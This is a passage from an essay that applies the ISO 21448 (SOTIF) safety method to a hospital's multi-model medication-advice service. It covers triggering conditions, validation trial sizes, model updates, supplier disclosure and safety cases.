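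*Exposure* is the share of questions for which a wrong dose would be dangerous. Suppose 2% of questions are about slow-release tablets, where the danger is greatest, and the service gives a hazardous reply to one in 4,000 of those. That produces one hazardous reply about these tablets per 200,000 questions overall. If the hospital opens a pain clinic and the tablets' share of questions rises to 8%, the rate rises to one in 50,000, although no model has changed. The National Academies describe the same problem in medical imaging, where developers train a system at a university hospital and another hospital then uses it on a very different mix of patients.

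The hospital rates *controllability* as C3, the class for harm that people can rarely prevent. A patient could compare the reply with the packet, but probably asked because the packet was unclear, and no one is watching the system as a driver or supervisor would.

The opposite error can also do harm, because a patient might stop taking a medicine they need. Carmakers have the same difficulty with automatic emergency braking, which can hurt people by failing to brake or by braking without cause. Making every reply more cautious would therefore reduce one hazard and increase the other.

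SOTIF's concept of foreseeable misuse applies easily to a pipeline of foundation models. ISO distinguishes direct misuse, which can trigger the hazardous behaviour, from indirect misuse, which makes the behaviour harder to control or its effects more severe. A patient who uses their own account to ask about a relative's tablets commits direct misuse, because the service looks up the wrong prescription. Ignoring an instruction to check the packet is indirect misuse.

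### Two ways to cause an overdose

The drafting model has a performance insufficiency because it sometimes fails to account for a warning when a question describes a complicated history. The triggering condition is a patient's question about how to catch up after missing two doses. The leaflet warns against doubling a dose, but the draft advises taking both missed tablets at once. The patient receives this advice only if the checking model also fails to account for the warning, so this is a multiple-point functional insufficiency in ISO's terms.

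Another insufficiency lies in the hand-over between models. One medicine comes as standard tablets, taken every six hours, and slow-release tablets, taken once a day, and a single leaflet covers both. The software that prepares leaflets for retrieval splits them into passages, and it puts the heading "Standard tablets" in a different passage from the instructions below it.

The triggering condition is a question about this medicine from a patient who has the slow-release tablets. The retrieval model finds a passage that says to take one tablet every six hours. The drafting model repeats that instruction, and the checking model compares the reply with the same passage and accepts it. The patient takes four slow-release tablets a day instead of one.

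All three models could pass their own tests, which measure whether the passage is relevant, whether the draft is faithful to it, and whether the checker notices contradictions. Nobody had required a passage to state which form of the medicine it applies to. This insufficiency of specification results in an interaction failure.

Engineers could have found this problem by reasoning backwards from the hazard, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima do for braking. They would assume that the drafting model is perfectly faithful and ask which passages would still lead to an overdose. One answer is a passage that is correct but describes a different tablet. Engineers would need to know what the drafting model is supposed to do, but not how it works internally. However, this method gives no numerical limit, because no equation relates passages to overdoses.

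ISO 21448 suggests several kinds of remedy, and three of them apply here. The hospital can modify the system by attaching the medicine's name and form to every passage and having ordinary code compare them with the patient's prescription. It can restrict the function by removing from the list any medicine that comes in two forms. Or it can hand over authority by sending questions about those medicines to a pharmacist. The code check is the most attractive remedy because engineers can verify it fully, but it depends on an up-to-date prescription record.

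Someone might also deliberately plant a false dose in the leaflet collection. Such an attack falls outside SOTIF. For road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks, and the hospital would need an equivalent security analysis. The comparison of names and forms would catch a passage about the wrong tablet, whether planted or accidental, but would miss a false dose in a passage with the right name and form.

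### An acceptance criterion and a definition of error

The hospital has no equivalent of the traffic statistics that carmakers can use to set a tolerable accident rate. It could require the service to be at least as safe as its pharmacists. But if they make a dangerous mistake in fewer than one reply in 100,000, the hospital would have to audit several hundred thousand replies to confirm this. The hospital therefore sets the limit by judgement, at one hazardous reply per 100,000 questions. At 400 questions a day, this allows about three hazardous replies every two years.

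The hospital also has to define a hazardous reply, and two pharmacists may disagree about whether vague advice is dangerous. The hospital can avoid most disputes by counting a reply as hazardous only if it advises more than the maximum daily dose given in the leaflet for the patient's own tablets. But a reply that frightens a patient into stopping treatment would then count as safe, so the hospital needs separate criteria for other harms, and some of these harms may have no clear definition.

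### The validation plan

1. *Known scenarios.* Engineers test the conditions they have already identified, such as missed doses, passages without headings, and out-of-date prescriptions.
2. *Unknown scenarios.* They search for triggering conditions that nobody has thought of, partly with questions written by a language model.
3. *A supervised trial.* The complete service drafts replies to real questions, and a pharmacist approves each one before it goes out.
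4. *Monitoring after release.* Pharmacists read a random sample of replies, and the hospital investigates any overdose among patients who used the service.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* offers a model for the second step. It counts a generated scenario as a triggering condition if, at any moment in the simulated run, a safety measure g falls below zero. For the overdose hazard, the hospital could define

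g = maximum daily dose for the patient's tablets − daily dose in the reply.

Software could then search for questions that make g negative. This finds failures but does not show how often they would occur in use, because the mix of generated questions differs from the mix of real ones, so the failure rate has to come from the supervised trial.

### How many questions?

The rule that gave 3X kilometres for a test fleet also applies here. If N independent trials produce no hazardous reply, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate of such replies is below about 3/N. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 trials without a hazardous reply, or about 474,000 in total if one occurs.

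At 400 questions a day, 300,000 trials take about two years. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to judge each reply, the marking takes 10,000 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work. The supervised trial spreads this work over a period when pharmacists would have been answering the questions anyway.

A system that meets the limit can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a hazardous reply. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. The hospital's service therefore has to be much safer than the limit requires to have a good chance of passing.

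If all versions of a question succeed or fail together, testers who reword 3,000 questions a hundred times each have still run only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000. They also cannot repair a fault and then count a second run on the same questions as new evidence.

Testing for a single cause can require far fewer questions. The tablet mix-up can happen only when a medicine comes in two forms. If questions about such medicines make up 2% of the total, testing 12,000 of them without an overdose would show that they contribute less than one hazardous reply per 200,000 questions overall. But this test does not cover the other 98%, so it cannot replace the full trial.

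### When the hospital replaces a model

These results apply to the three models in the trial. When a model is replaced, the requirements still apply but the measured probabilities do not, as Bensalem and colleagues argued for contracts. Even a small update can matter. Feakins and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a model on seemingly harmless data had unintended effects.

If the hospital could choose among three versions of each model, there would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible systems. Testing all of them in full would take 8.1 million trials, or 55 years of questions. The hospital only has to test the combinations it uses, but a supplier that updates its model every few months would interrupt every two-year test.

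Stored hand-overs can reduce the work. The checking model in this pipeline only accepts a reply or diverts it to a pharmacist, so if the hospital replaces that model alone, engineers can run the new version on the stored replies and reuse the pharmacists' verdicts. If the hospital replaces the retrieval model, engineers can compare the passages that the old and new versions return. If the passages are identical for, say, 95% of the questions, the old replies to those questions remain valid samples of what the drafting model would write, and pharmacists need to mark only 15,000 new replies.

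No such shortcut is available when the drafting model is replaced, since every reply may change. The same is true if the checking model sends comments back to the drafting model, because a different checker would then lead to different drafts. Choosing a pipeline without loops is therefore a safety decision as well as an engineering one. The hospital can use any of these shortcuts only if it knows when a model has changed.

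### Analysing a part without knowing the product

The hospital buys its models from suppliers that know nothing about its leaflets. Car suppliers are often in a similar position, so they develop a component on documented assumptions about the rest of the car. ISO 21448 calls such a component an *element out of context*, and the carmaker has to check that the assumptions hold in its vehicle.

Conrad and Schildbach apply SOTIF to a path planner in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*. They wanted a planner that carmakers could use in three products, from a lane-keeping assistant to a fully automated motorway pilot. They assumed that the planner would operate on German motorways and receive a complete list of nearby objects every 50 milliseconds, with reliable predictions of each object's movement for the next 6 seconds. They also assumed safety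 requirements for the planner, such as producing a path within 30 milliseconds.

They then worked through the standard's suggested methods and listed 40 triggering conditions and 14 functional insufficiencies. For example, the planner plans only 6 seconds ahead, so it may not be able to stop for an obstacle just beyond that horizon. The original domain included roads so slippery that braking could not exceed about 1.5 m/s². A car there can stop within 6 seconds only if it is travelling at about 32 km/h or less, but the domain allowed 130 km/h.

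Conrad and Schildbach responded by tying the maximum speed to the available braking and raising the minimum temperature from −20°C to 4°C. They also restricted the planner to motorways with game fences, because a large animal could otherwise appear too suddenly. They turned some conditions into requirements for the carmaker, including a separate emergency planner for encounters with wrong-way drivers.

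The analysis covers the planner thoroughly but does not cover the hand-overs to it from other components. The planner may assume that all its inputs are current and correct, but the predictions in Tempe were not. Many of the 40 conditions come from reasoning and brainstorming, and Conrad and Schildbach leave some of them for later simulations to confirm.

### What model suppliers would have to disclose

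For the hospital to use this approach, a supplier would have to provide the same kind of document for a foundation model. ISO 21448 imposes no such duty on model suppliers, but its logic suggests what the document should contain:

- the uses that the supplier analysed, such as answering questions from supplied passages in English, and the assumptions behind them
- known insufficiencies and their triggering conditions, for instance that the model tends to drop exceptions from long passages
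- error rates for each group of conditions, with the test questions and raw answers, so that a customer can count the errors that two models share
- any filters, hidden instructions or routing between models that the supplier adds
- training data or parent models in common with other products, which may cause a checking model to fail along with the model it checks
- a fixed version number, notice before any change, and a guaranteed period in which the old version stays available

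The filters matter because refusing a request can itself be hazardous, as it was when the driver in the Talk2Drive test asked to stop.

Version control is the easiest of these to provide and a list of triggering conditions is the hardest, because even a willing supplier may be unable to write one. Conrad and Schildbach could examine the planner's formulas and identify where each would fail, but nobody can examine a large language model this way. Feakins and colleagues note that carmakers could previously require a supplier to follow good practice from data collection through to testing, whereas the deployer of a general-purpose model controls neither its data nor its training. They think this makes choosing the model and monitoring it during use more important.

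A customer who downloads and runs an open-weight model avoids unannounced changes but still lacks a list of the model's insufficiencies. A supplier could still help by analysing the model in a few common roles, such as drafting from given passages, and stating that the analysis covers only those roles.

### A safety case for the service

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case for one learned component in the context of its system. They developed it mainly for conventional models such as image classifiers, not large language models. The hospital could complete only part of it for a model it buys.

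| AMLAS stage | Can the hospital do it? |
|---|---|
| Define the component's role in the system | Yes |
| Derive its safety requirements | Yes |
| Justify the data | Only its own test data |
| Justify the training | No |
| Verify the model on new inputs | Yes |
| Check it within the deployed system | Yes |

The argument for each component therefore rests almost entirely on testing. Three such arguments would still not cover the tablet mix-up, because every model involved meets its own requirements. A compound system also needs claims about the hand-overs between models and the service as a whole.

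| Level | Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | At most 1 in 1,000 drafts contradicts its passage dangerously, and the checking model misses at most 1 in 100 of these | Marked drafts from real questions | A new version of either model |
| Hand-overs | Every passage carries the right medicine and form, and code blocks any mismatch with the prescription | Verified code, an audit of the labels, tests with deliberately wrong labels | An out-of-date prescription record |
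| Whole service | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 replies within the domain advises an overdose | The supervised trial | A change in patients or their questions |

The two component rates multiply to one in 100,000, but they cover only drafts that contradict their passages. Testing the components separately does not reduce the number of questions needed either, because collecting the roughly 300 dangerous drafts required to test the checking model would take 300,000 questions. The component claims still help engineers locate a fault when the claim about the whole service fails.

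The National Academies recommend that a separate team carry out verification and collect its own data. For the hospital, this would mean using testers who did not write the list of known triggering conditions. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, because close agreement among the teams suggests that the requirements are valid. If one team required each passage to include the form of the medicine and another did not, the disagreement would reveal the fault before any testing.

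Some assumptions cannot be checked before release. According to the National Academies, one is that the unfamiliar cases in a test resemble those that will occur in use. The hospital should state this assumption in the safety case and monitor whether it holds. If pharmacists find that patients increasingly ask about medicines they bought abroad, the assumption no longer holds, and the hospital has to revise the domain or withdraw the claim.

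### Narrow services and general-purpose agents

Khlaaf argues that evaluating the risk of general models is intractable without an operational design domain, because such models have too many possible uses. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements, rather than certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose. Similarly, Khlaaf would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, even when several uses share a risk, because the source and consequences of that risk may differ between uses.

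The medication service supports this view. Nearly every SOTIF step produced something the hospital could use, and the analysis revealed a fault in how the models interacted that component tests would have missed. The method worked because someone could state what patients may ask, which replies are hazardous, and what each model passes to the next.

A general-purpose agent may have none of these. If its user can ask it to book travel one day and reorganise a database the next, nobody can estimate exposure or write one definition of a hazardous action. The agent also chooses its tools and their order during the run, so engineers cannot list the hand-overs in advance. Dividing its work into 50 tasks and analysing each would leave 1,225 pairs of tasks that might interfere with each other. The trial would be no easier, because 300,000 varied tasks are not repeated trials of one well-defined function,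 and an average over them could hide a dangerous task that few users request.

Even for narrow tasks, the method is better at finding faults than at proving that failures are very rare. The National Academies conclude that learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use, partly because the statistical methods behind them give too little weight to rare events. A hospital that accepts one hazardous reply in 100,000 might need a two-year trial to show that a system meets that limit, but a limit of one in ten million would require a 200-year trial.

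Developers of general-purpose agents could still apply SOTIF to part of what an agent does. Under the autonomy envelope that Bensalem and colleagues propose, an agent could act freely in domains that engineers have analysed, and would need approval or lose access to some tools elsewhere. This seems the most practical way to extend SOTIF, but the software has to identify each request's domain correctly. If it classifies an unfamiliar request as a familiar one, the agent acts without approval on a task that engineers have not analysed.
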